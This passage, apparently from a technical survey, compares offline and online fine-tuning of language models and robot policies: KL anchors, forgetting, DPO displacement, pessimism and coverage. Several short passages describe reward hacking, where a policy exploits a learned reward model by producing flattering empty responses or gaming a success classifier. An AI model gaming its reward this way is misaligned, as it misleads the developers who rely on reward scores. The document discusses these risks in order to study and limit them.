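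They disagree about whether the dip is avoidable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some of it may not be, but ANCHOR's small drops in the kitchen show that most of it was avoidable there. ANCHOR doesn't make warm-up unnecessary, though, since all the main runs, including ANCHOR's, began with 5,000 warm-up steps.

Keeping the old data doesn't reliably prevent the dip either. When Cho and colleagues removed CQL's pessimism in a further control on four tasks, the early drop averaged 0.50 with the old data and 0.51 without it. Combining the old data with pessimism reduced the drop to 0.40 but also lowered the average final score from 0.85 to 0.75.

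### Why online training forgets less than SFT

SFT doesn't produce a critic, so a language model is less exposed to this kind of collapse. More often, training on one task makes the model worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this forgetting under SFT and GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Because settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

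When the models reached equal skill on the new task, those trained with GRPO had kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while those trained with SFT had lost a substantial part of it. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so an explicit anchor can't explain the difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern with OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In a simulator, the model learned to pick up a can placed at any of 100 grid positions. For SFT, they used ten recordings per position of another robot model succeeding at the task. For online training, they used REINFORCE with five new attempts per position in each round and a reward only for success. They measured forgetting by testing how well the model could still open and close drawers.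 When both methods reached equal skill at picking up the can, online training had preserved more of the drawer skill. This experiment used no bootstrapping critic, so it is closer to language-model training than to ANCHOR.

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy problem small enough that they could train networks on it to completion hundreds of times. A small network learned to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the network could label the images correctly in many ways. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

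The KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured only on the digits, predicted how much performance the network lost on clothing. A single curve fit both SFT and online training and explained 96% of the variation in that loss. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%. Measuring KL this way requires no data from the old tasks, so a developer can track it during training.

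Online training tends to keep this divergence small because it samples the model's own responses and reinforces the correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Online training moves it towards 75% A and 25% B, which is the closest to the starting model of all the policies that always succeed, with a KL divergence of 0.92. If every SFT example uses method B, SFT moves the model towards 100% B, at a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training finds the closest successful policy under simplified conditions, which neural networks don't fully meet.

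They also tested the explanation directly by calculating, for the toy problem, the correct labels that would keep the network closest to its starting point and using them for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with online training. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the behaviour the model ends up with, and that online training gives no protection beyond its effect on that behaviour. They didn't study online algorithms that reuse older experience, such as SAC, so the finding may not extend to most of the robot methods above.

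### Fresh data matters more than the penalty

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the penalty or the fresh data prevents forgetting. The study trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured the average loss in performance on the others. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss is a small improvement.

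| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
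| Qwen 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs had a KL penalty weight of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues set it to zero, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama trained to follow instructions.

They then varied when the model wrote the SFT data. When they trained on correct responses that the model had written before training began, it still forgot a lot. When they had the model write new responses at the start of each pass over the data, it forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy was similar to or higher than with ordinary SFT. So a developer may get most of the protection against forgetting without generating new responses at every step.

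Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, a weaker link than Shenfeld and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from the method, since Chen and colleagues pooled tasks whose KL values differ by more than a factor of ten, while Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve. But some results also directly contradicted the link. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge, SFT on another model's responses moved the model further from its starting point than SFT on its own responses (48 against 39), but caused less forgetting (29 points against 35).

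Online training doesn't always protect other skills. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, it began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the starting policy did. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reported losses in real models. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, using either SFT or GRPO. These are some of their scores on other tasks:

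| Benchmark | Qwen: start | Qwen: SFT | Qwen: GRPO | Gemma: start | Gemma: SFT | Gemma: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |

Training with GRPO on the same problems made Qwen worse at using tools but made Gemma better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that online training makes a model favour the reasoning strategies that work on the training problems, so its performance on another task improves or declines depending on whether those strategies suit that task.

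SFT usually did more damage, but on graduate-level science it improved Qwen more than GRPO did. The comparison with SFT is also less controlled than in the other two studies, because the SFT and GRPO versions weren't equally good at mathematics. On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen scored 63 after SFT and 33 after GRPO. On two other benchmarks, both models scored exactly zero after SFT. Guessing would normally score higher, so the models may have produced unusable output rather than lost knowledge.

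### When the reward is a learned model

A third use of an anchor is to limit how much the policy exploits a reward model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score may exploit them. Suppose the starting model writes an empty but flattering response 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 2 points above an honest one. By the formula above, the flattering response becomes 7% likely with β at 1 and 99.6% likely with a weaker anchor, β at 0.2.

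Online training corrects a critic's overestimates, but a language model that exploits a reward model keeps getting high scores, so further training only strengthens the exploit. The three uses of anchoring therefore call for different decisions about releasing the model from its starting policy.

| Purpose of the anchor | Does further training correct the underlying error? | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
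| Preventing an early collapse | Usually, as the critic learns | Gradually, early in online training |
| Retaining other skills | No, unless the training data includes them | Only while tests of those skills stay stable |
| Limiting exploitation of a learned reward | No, unless the developer improves the reward model | Not while training continues on the same reward model |

The ordinary penalty also preserves other skills only indirectly. It compares the two policies on the training prompts, so a model can change its behaviour on other prompts with little penalty. Wołczyk and colleagues preserved their robot's later skills by applying the restraint in states from those later jobs. A developer who knows which skills matter could similarly add prompts that test them to the training set.

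### Why some reasoning recipes use no penalty

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check often replaces the reward model, so there is less to exploit. GRPO has no critic whose errors could push the policy in the wrong direction, and training on fresh responses already limits forgetting. There is therefore much less reason to penalize the model for moving away from its starting policy. The penalty can still hold the model back, because it may need to move far from that policy to learn long reasoning.

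*Kevin* (2025) reports this drawback in training a model to write programs for graphics processors over several turns. The model had begun to produce repetitive nonsense, so the researchers tried to stabilize it with a KL penalty weighted at 0.001. The reward stopped improving with the penalty but kept rising without it. They dropped the penalty and limited the size of each update instead, which worked in their setting.

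*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a zero weight removes the starting model from the objective, which allows forgetting. A policy that solves every training problem gets the maximum reward even if it has lost other abilities. Shenfeld's results suggest that training on fresh responses tends to find a solution near the starting model anyway, but Cheng's losses show that it may not be near enough to prevent forgetting.

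*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the reasons for removing the penalty apply mostly to base models that haven't been through SFT. A model that already reasons well needs to change less, and moving it far from its starting policy could damage abilities it already has. The paper kept the penalty partly to preserve *entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. When entropy collapses, the model writes nearly the same response to a prompt every time, which leaves GRPO few differences to compare.

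### Weakening or moving the anchor

Some language-model recipes now reduce the penalty during training, much as ANCHOR does. In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to write database queries with the help of tools. They set the KL weight to 0.005 at the start, 0.001 from step 40 and zero from step 80. In a comparison run with no penalty, entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off, while the run with the decaying penalty kept improving. They compared their schedule only with a weight of zero, so the result supports an early anchor but doesn't show that releasing it was better than keeping it.

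*KDRL* (2025) compared constant and decaying penalty weights and found that gradually reducing the weight made training more effective. But the penalty pulled the model towards a stronger teacher, so the early phase added new ability as well as protecting existing ability. The result is therefore only loosely comparable to anchoring a model to its own starting policy.

Another option is to move the anchor. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the penalty can dominate training as the model drifts from its reference, until the policy hardly changes. The researchers therefore reset the reference model periodically. If the new reference is the current model, the penalty drops to zero and then grows again as training continues.

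The closed-form solution shows how much freedom this gives. If the values stay the same and the policy reaches its ideal solution before each reset, then after n rounds

πₙ(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp(n · Q(s, a) / β)

This is the solution for a single anchor with weight β/n. In the two-action example with β = 1, the chance of choosing A falls from 90% to 88% in the first round, to 55% after ten rounds and to 14% after twenty. Resets therefore let the policy move as far as a weak anchor would, but in small steps, which leaves time to correct a wrong estimate.

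Cho and colleagues ran a similar comparison on robots. To work without old data, they adapted PROTO, an earlier method whose reference slowly follows the current policy. The adapted PROTO did about as well as ANCHOR in a large maze. On pen-turning, its early drop was 0.46, compared with 0.14 for ANCHOR's fixed reference, but it nearly caught up by the end.

After several resets, a small KL penalty shows only that the model has changed little since the last reset. A developer who resets the reference should keep the original model and continue measuring the distance from it, along with performance on tasks outside the training data.

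## Moving preference tuning from fixed pairs to fresh responses

DPO has its own KL anchor, because its loss comes from the formula for the best anchored policy. But offline DPO computes that loss only from the two responses in each recorded pair, so the model's probabilities for other responses can change a great deal without affecting the loss. Online DPO replaces the recorded pairs with responses the model has just written, which usually gives better results. The reasons for this improvement differ from those in robotics, partly because DPO does not pass a critic to the online stage.

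### What the DPO loss leaves open

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) set out the derivation. Let x be a prompt, y a response, r the reward and π_ref the starting model, which DPO papers call the reference. They take the formula given earlier for the best policy π* under a KL penalty of weight β, with r in place of Q, and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

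Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But preference data depends only on differences in reward. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about how people choose, gives the preferred response y_w a probability of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) of beating the rejected response y_l. Both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

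loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Each of the two terms inside σ is a response's *implicit reward*, and the difference between them is the *margin*.

If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the first 73% of the time. It predicts the same for rewards of 101 and 100. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so preference pairs contain no information about the absolute level of reward. Cal-QL calculates its floor by adding up recorded rewards, which can't be done with preference pairs because they don't include rewards.

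This missing level does no harm when online training begins. Online DPO compares two responses and GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a constant cancels in both. A developer can also make the DPO model the new reference, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues did in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). The model and its reference are then identical, so every implicit reward starts at zero, and online training doesn't have to correct low values like those CQL leaves.

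### A wider margin but a less likely answer

The missing level can do harm earlier, during offline training. The table shows invented log-probabilities for one pair and two possible results of training, with β = 0.1.

| | Reference | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −10 | −14 | −8 |
| Rejected response | −12 | −20 | −14 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

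Both results have the same loss. But in the first, the preferred response became 55 times less likely and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, the lost probability went to responses outside the pair, which nobody has compared with anything.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this *likelihood displacement* and shows that it can be catastrophic even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token responses. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. The paper also notes that displacement can be harmless, for example when the probability goes to an equally good paraphrase.

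*DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data and identified the similarity between the two responses as an important cause. In UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better and worse responses, so the two are often similar. An update that makes one less likely can easily make the other less likely too.

Displacement may be less of a problem with fresh responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used online and semi-online DPO on mathematics problems, and the log-probabilities of preferred responses didn't fall much. Adding an imitation loss on those responses, a common remedy for displacement, didn't help. They tested this on only one starting model, so it may not hold for others.

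### Giving DPO a scale

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, propose a remedy with a name much like Cal-QL's. They add two squared penalties to the preference loss:

(log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − 1/(2β))² + (log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] + 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target log-ratios are 5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. In the first result in the table, the log-ratios are −4 and −8, so the penalties are 81 and 9. In the second, they are 2 and −2, so both penalties are 9. The new loss is therefore lower for the second result, in which the preferred response became more likely.

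Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward of preferred responses fell below zero with DPO, but stayed positive and kept rising with Cal-DPO. The Cal-DPO model also did significantly better on reasoning benchmarks. These are gains for the offline model, so they don't show that calibration makes the move to online training smoother.

Cal-DPO's scale is also less meaningful than Cal-QL's. Cal-DPO can use true rewards where they exist, but for ordinary preference pairs Xiao and colleagues assign ½ to the preferred response and −½ to the rejected one. A good answer paired with a terrible one therefore gets the same targets as two answers of almost equal quality.

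Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. This stops the margin from growing without limit, but it sets only the margin's size, not its level. The two results in the table have equal margins, so IPO also gives them the same loss.

Hu and colleagues prove a limitation of DPO, IPO and similar losses. Suppose the reference model already answers some prompts ideally and others badly. Under fairly mild assumptions, any policy that minimizes such a loss and improves on the prompts the reference answers badly must get worse on those it answers ideally. Every prompt starts with zero margin, and the model can nearly always lower the loss by moving away from the reference, even where the reference was right. Cal-DPO's fixed targets also push the model away from the reference on every prompt.

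### Pessimism when comparisons are scarce

In preference tuning, pessimism means trusting a reward estimate less when few comparisons support it. Suppose a reward model gives plain explanations a score of 1.0, based on thousands of comparisons, with a likely error of 0.1. It gives answers in verse a score of 1.5, based on only a few comparisons, with a likely error of 1.0. A method that subtracts the likely error from each score ranks plain explanations first, at 0.9 against 0.5.

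Estimating the likely error is difficult for a large model, so researchers have found indirect ways to be pessimistic. Some train several reward models, which takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues (2024) instead change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their method, χPO, adds a term based on chi-squared divergence, and Swamy and colleagues count it as a form of offline pessimism. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. If training raises a response's probability from 0.01% to 50%, the ratio is 5,000, and the response contributes about 4 to the KL divergence but 2,500 to the chi-squared divergence. χPO therefore strongly discourages the model from adopting responses that the reference model rarely produced.

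Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, take a third approach with DPO-COV. When several reward functions explain the labels about equally well, their method favours the one under which the best policy has the smallest advantage over a baseline. In the DPO version, this turns into a simple extra term in the loss:

−βη · log π(y_w|x)

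This is the SFT loss on the preferred response, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. It also counteracts displacement, because the loss now rises when the preferred response becomes less likely.

The term was very weak in practice. Their test of pessimism alone used a β of 0.05 and an η of 0.005. In the first result in the table, the extra term would add 0.001 to the loss, while the wider margin would lower it by 0.095. After correction for length, the resulting model won 5.5% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, compared with 6.3% for plain DPO and 4.9% for the model before preference tuning.

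DPO-COV combines pessimism with an allowance for wrong labels and a penalty on long responses. Its win rate was 7.6% with all three parts, 7.0% with only the allowance for wrong labels, and 7.3% with only the length penalty. Chen and colleagues didn't test those last two parts together without pessimism, so the results don't show that pessimism contributed anything.

### Reversing the sign online

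For online training, DPO-COV reverses the sign of the extra term. In each round, the reference writes one response, the current model writes another, and a judge such as GPT-4 picks the better. The loss now contains

+βη · log π(y_ref|x)

where y_ref is the reference's response. Lowering this term makes the reference's usual responses less likely, which pushes the model to try something else. In the example with the verse, an *optimistic* method adds the likely error, so verse scores 2.5 and the explanation 1.1. The model writes some verse, the judge compares it with other responses, and the estimate improves.

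Dropping CQL's penalty online has a similar purpose. Once an agent can try an unfamiliar action, pessimism mainly delays learning what the action is worth. But dropping the penalty only removes the pessimism, while optimism makes the agent favour unfamiliar actions.

The change is riskier for a CQL agent, because its critic keeps the low values after the penalty is removed. A model trained with pessimistic DPO doesn't have that problem, but it may write unfamiliar responses so rarely that it learns about them slowly.

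Optimism needs accurate feedback, which a robot gets from the task itself. A language model's responses are often scored by a reward model, which may have learned from the same scarce comparisons that left their quality uncertain. Optimism then leads the language model towards responses whose scores are least reliable. The guarantee Chen and colleagues prove assumes that labels follow people's true preferences apart from a limited amount of noise.

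### Coverage

DPO's anchor is weak on responses missing from the dataset. If a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A with B, the anchor is weak on C.

| | A | B | C | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 |
| Result 1 | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Result 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 3.86 |

In both results A is nine times as likely as B, so the DPO loss is identical. An online method would detect the difference immediately, because nine out of ten responses sampled in the second result would be C. The reward model would score those responses, and the KL penalty would include them.

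Swamy and colleagues summarize a proof by Song and colleagues (2024) that DPO and IPO need preference data with broader coverage than online methods do. Without it, DPO and IPO can't reliably keep the model close to the reference. An online method still needs preference data to train its reward model, but it can measure how far the model has moved from the reference by sampling responses, whatever the preference data contains.

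Coverage can also improve during training. Suppose the model writes the best kind of response 1% of the time. Only 2% of its response pairs include one, so most comparisons provide no information about it. If the first update raises that share to 20%, then 36% of the next pairs include one, which provides much more useful data for the next update.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove this for a simplified class of models. Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the best policy, R limit how far apart the two can be, and ε be the acceptable error. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is

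- offline, in the worst case: C / ε²
- online: the larger of R² / ε² and C · log(R / ε)

With C at 1,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, the offline method needs 100,000 comparisons and the online method needs about 3,900. The proof assumes large batches and accurate feedback. If the judge is biased, the model ends up with the judge's preferences. Both methods need roughly C comparisons before the model learns much, so fresh sampling doesn't help with a response that the model almost never writes.

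Kim and colleagues suggest remedying that too, by drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover many kinds of response. In theory, training then takes only two rounds, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on C. RLPD also fills half of each batch with old data, but it uses whatever recordings exist rather than data chosen for coverage.

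The experiments fit the main prediction. On a summarization task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model kept improving over five rounds of new responses. A model that trained for five passes over the first round's responses stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected win rate of 32.0%. Three passes over fixed responses raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds of fresh responses raised it to 45.4%. Neither experiment measured coverage, so other explanations for the advantage of fresh responses remain possible.

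### How fresh the responses need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model writes new responses during training. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and even the offline runs used responses that this model had written before training. The runs therefore differed in how old the responses were rather than in which model wrote them. The researchers used mathematics problems with an automatic check in one set of runs, and chat prompts with a reward model in another. They measured mathematics performance on MATH-500 and NuminaMath, and chat performance on Arena-Hard.

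| Training | New responses | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | – | – | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 50.4 |
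| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. On Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 steps instead of every step seems to have lowered the score by several points, although the same two models scored within two points of each other on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark. Whether the responses were old or new mattered more than whether training used DPO or GRPO.

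The mathematics result is similar to the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that producing new responses at the start of each pass gives much of the protection against forgetting. Semi-online training is also easier to run, because many machines can generate the next set of responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

### Rival explanations for the online advantage

Online training has a clear advantage in mathematics because the automatic check gives new information about each new response. The advantage is harder to explain with a reward model, because its scores come from the old preference data. Scoring more responses with it can't reveal anything new about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training have the same ideal solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

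In their experiments, online DPO still beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 points in win rate, whether they used all the preference data or only part of it. They trained Pythia models to summarize posts and used the DPO loss throughout, so only the data differed. For online DPO, the model generated 25 responses per prompt, and the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as offline DPO and trained on the same preferences.

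They then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO trains for longer | Give both the same number of updates | Online still won |
| Online DPO stays closer to the reference | Use the same anchor for both | Online still won |
| Extra samples make the problem easier to solve | Nearly triple the number of prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only responses from the SFT model | Online training still improved an offline DPO model |
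| Judging a summary is easier than writing one | Choose tasks where judging is no easier | The advantage almost disappeared |

They favour the last explanation. If good summaries follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn the rule from limited data, and online training then finds a policy that fits it. Offline DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly.

The last test used two tasks. In the first, the model wrote summaries of only two words, and online training improved the offline model's win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, the reward measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with one particular human summary. A judge needs to know that summary to score a response, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement, while another pass of offline DPO gave a slight one, so the offline model hadn't reached its limit.

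A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several responses as one of the same size, which also supports their view. But two-word summaries differ from full ones in many ways, including how much room they leave for improvement. Swamy and colleagues also accept that the evidence doesn't rule out coverage as a contributing cause. Still, the evidence suggests that a developer should expect less from online training when the reward model is no easier to learn than the task itself.

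### When training exploits the reward model

Online training also gives the model more opportunities to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If 25 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the highest score will be too high by about two standard deviations on average. Random errors largely cancel across prompts, but the model can exploit a consistent bias further with each round of new responses.

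In Lanchantin's chat runs, responses generally got longer as online training continued, because the reward model favoured long ones. The researchers chose checkpoints by a length-corrected score, which worked well on their benchmarks. But online training on chat alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave 33.3, so the chat stage erased all the gains from the mathematics stage. Mixing the two kinds of prompts gave 57.3 on MATH-500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

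Offline DPO can outperform online DPO. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tuned a 9-billion-parameter European language model and tested it on seven Danish tasks. Offline DPO, using pairs of the model's own responses, raised the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept it there. Online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied much more.

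They blame a feedback loop in which the model exploits the biases of an external reward model. In offline training, the reward model labels a fixed set of responses once, so the model can't generate new responses that exploit those biases and get rewarded for them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model, and their online runs clearly beat their offline ones, so an external reward model can't be enough to cause the problem.

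The Danish comparison may have a simpler explanation. The offline pairs came from 64 responses per prompt, but the online version used only 16 to save computation, so it had fewer responses from which to choose good and bad examples. Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method. They could have tested for exploitation by checking whether the reward model's scores kept rising while the Danish scores stayed the same.

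### Starting from a DPO model

Robotics researchers discovered the early fall in performance by testing agents often at the start of online training. The preference experiments above show no such fall, but the researchers tested their models too rarely to rule one out. Only Swamy and colleagues continued online from a model trained with offline DPO, and they report the result at the end of each stage. The online stage improved the model, but a brief dip during it wouldn't have shown up. Kim and colleagues report scores after each complete round, and the first round raised the chat model's win rate from 32.0% to 39.8%.

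A developer could find out with little compute by starting one run from the SFT checkpoint and another from the DPO checkpoint, then testing the model every few updates during the first hundred or so. An independent judge should score the responses alongside the reward model. If the judge's scores fall while the reward model's rise, the model is exploiting the reward model. If both sets of scores fall and then recover, the pattern resembles unlearning in robots, although it would need a different explanation.

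The developer must also choose a reference for the online stage, and the evidence conflicts. Kim and colleagues argue for keeping the original reference, because repeated resets act like a steadily weaker pull toward it, until the model always gives the same response. They tested REBEL, a method that resets its reference and trains on differences in reward instead of preference labels. Its win rate on chat peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward the model had already learned kept improving, to 44.1%.

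Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite problem in mathematics. When they kept the original reference during online DPO, responses were more likely to suddenly become much shorter, and accuracy fell along with length. Updating the reference along with the model reduced that risk. The chat differences are only about a point, so updating the reference looks like the better choice for mathematics.

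## Which findings depend on continuous control

Robot control and language-model training differ in several ways, and a finding about robots could depend on any of them. Continuous movement is the most visible difference, but it may not be the most important. Some systems combine features of both settings. For example, a few language models learn from a bootstrapped critic, and some robots learn without one. Comparing these systems helps show which feature a finding depends on.

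### Continuous actions and bootstrapped critics

A robot can choose actions that lie between the recorded ones, and its critic assigns each one a value. In *Policy Agnostic RL*, Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained agents with Cal-QL but replaced the policy with a free search over this range, which starts from random actions and repeatedly narrows in on those the critic rates highest. After offline training, these agents scored at or near zero on every maze and kitchen task tested, because the search found actions whose values the critic greatly overestimated. Online training raised their scores, but these stayed well below the scores of agents whose search started from a trained policy's suggestions.

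A language model that picked the token with the highest Q-value would still need protection against tokens that never follow the given text in the training data, which are most of the vocabulary. Because tokens are discrete, the model can't move gradually from a recorded action towards a nearby one that the critic overrates, as a continuous-control policy can. But it can still pick an overrated token. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest Q-value among 100,000 equally good tokens will be too high by about 4.4 standard deviations on average.

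PPO and GRPO don't pick tokens that way. The downward spiral and the inherited pessimism both require training targets that contain value estimates, so neither can occur when a model learns only from observed final rewards, whether its actions are continuous or discrete.

A pretrained critic doesn't always help. In *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that on some hard problems, even a nearly optimal pretrained Q-function saves no online data over learning online from scratch. They also give an algorithm that does save data when the pretrained values meet a structural condition. So a language model doesn't necessarily lose much by starting without a critic.

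### Costly trials and unknown consequences

In *ConRFT* (Chen, Tian et al., 2025), 45 to 60 minutes of online training on a real robot arm yielded only about 80 to 120 attempts. A language model may write 512 responses for a single update. Roboticists therefore reuse each attempt many times, which makes the critic's errors and the choice of old data matter more. Language-model developers can discard a response after one or a few updates, so the robotics findings about using replay to save trials apply less to them. The case for replaying an expert's solution to a problem the model never solves still holds, because more sampling won't produce a solution.

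A developer can also have a language model continue the same half-finished solution as many times as needed. If 60 out of 100 continuations reach the right answer, the estimated value of that point is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.05, and no critic is needed. To do the same with a robot, someone would have to put every object back in the same place 100 times. Restarting partway through makes it easier to practise late steps before the model gets worse at them. But if the task involves tools, the developer has to restore the files or web pages along with the text.

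The effect of a token is also easy to predict, but only for a while. In the formal description that Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) use in *Q-SFT*, the environment replies once the model ends its turn, and the model can't know that reply in advance. Within a turn, if there is no discount and no reward before the end,

Q(text, token) = V(text + token)

A robot's next state can't be predicted from its current state and action alone, so comparing actions requires either a Q-function or a model of the physics. When a language model generates text, the state that follows each possible token is known, so a model of state values is enough to compare tokens. This weakens the case for a Q-function in language-model training, but only up to the end of the turn.

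### Broad pretraining and learned rewards

Most of the simulated robots in the earlier sections used small networks trained on a single task, so they had few other skills to lose. A broadly pretrained model has many more abilities that online training doesn't exercise, so a recovered score on the training task is weaker evidence that it has kept them.

Resetting a model also discards more if it has been pretrained. Resetting the networks sometimes worked best in the three-regimes experiments, but Li and colleagues think a full reset is often too drastic for pretrained models, which have learned much that the offline dataset doesn't contain.

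The reward is the least reliable way to distinguish robotics from language-model post-training, because real robots often have a learned reward too. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of success and failure to recognize when the robot had succeeded. They warn that the arm could learn to hold its gripper in a position that the classifier wrongly labels as success. The finding that online experience corrects overestimates therefore depends on a trustworthy reward, which is available for a mathematics problem with a known answer but may not be for a real robot.

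### What the mixed cases should show

The table lists the systems that share only some of these features.

| System | Actions | How the critic learns | Consequences of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on tokens | Tokens | Bootstrapping | Known within a turn |
| Agents on websites and devices | Tokens | Depends on the method | Unknown between turns |
| Large robot models with Cal-QL | Movements | Bootstrapping | Unknown |
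| Large robot models with observed returns | Movements | Final outcomes | Unknown |
| Q-chunking | Sequences of movements | Bootstrapping in fewer, longer steps | Unknown |

If continuous actions cause most of the value errors, Q-learning on tokens should be fairly safe, and every robot should need a calibration method like Cal-QL. If bootstrapping causes most of them, the errors should reappear when a language model uses a bootstrapped critic, and a robot that learns values from final outcomes should not need calibration.

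### Q-learning on tokens

The older method for this, ILQL, applies the ideas of IQL to text. It adds a new output layer to the language model to predict values. Hong and colleagues argue that this wastes part of pretraining, because the new layer starts from fresh weights and ignores the probabilities the model has already learned. Their own method, Q-SFT, turns those probabilities into value estimates:

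1. Train one copy of the model with ordinary SFT, to estimate how often the data contains each token in each situation, β(a|s).
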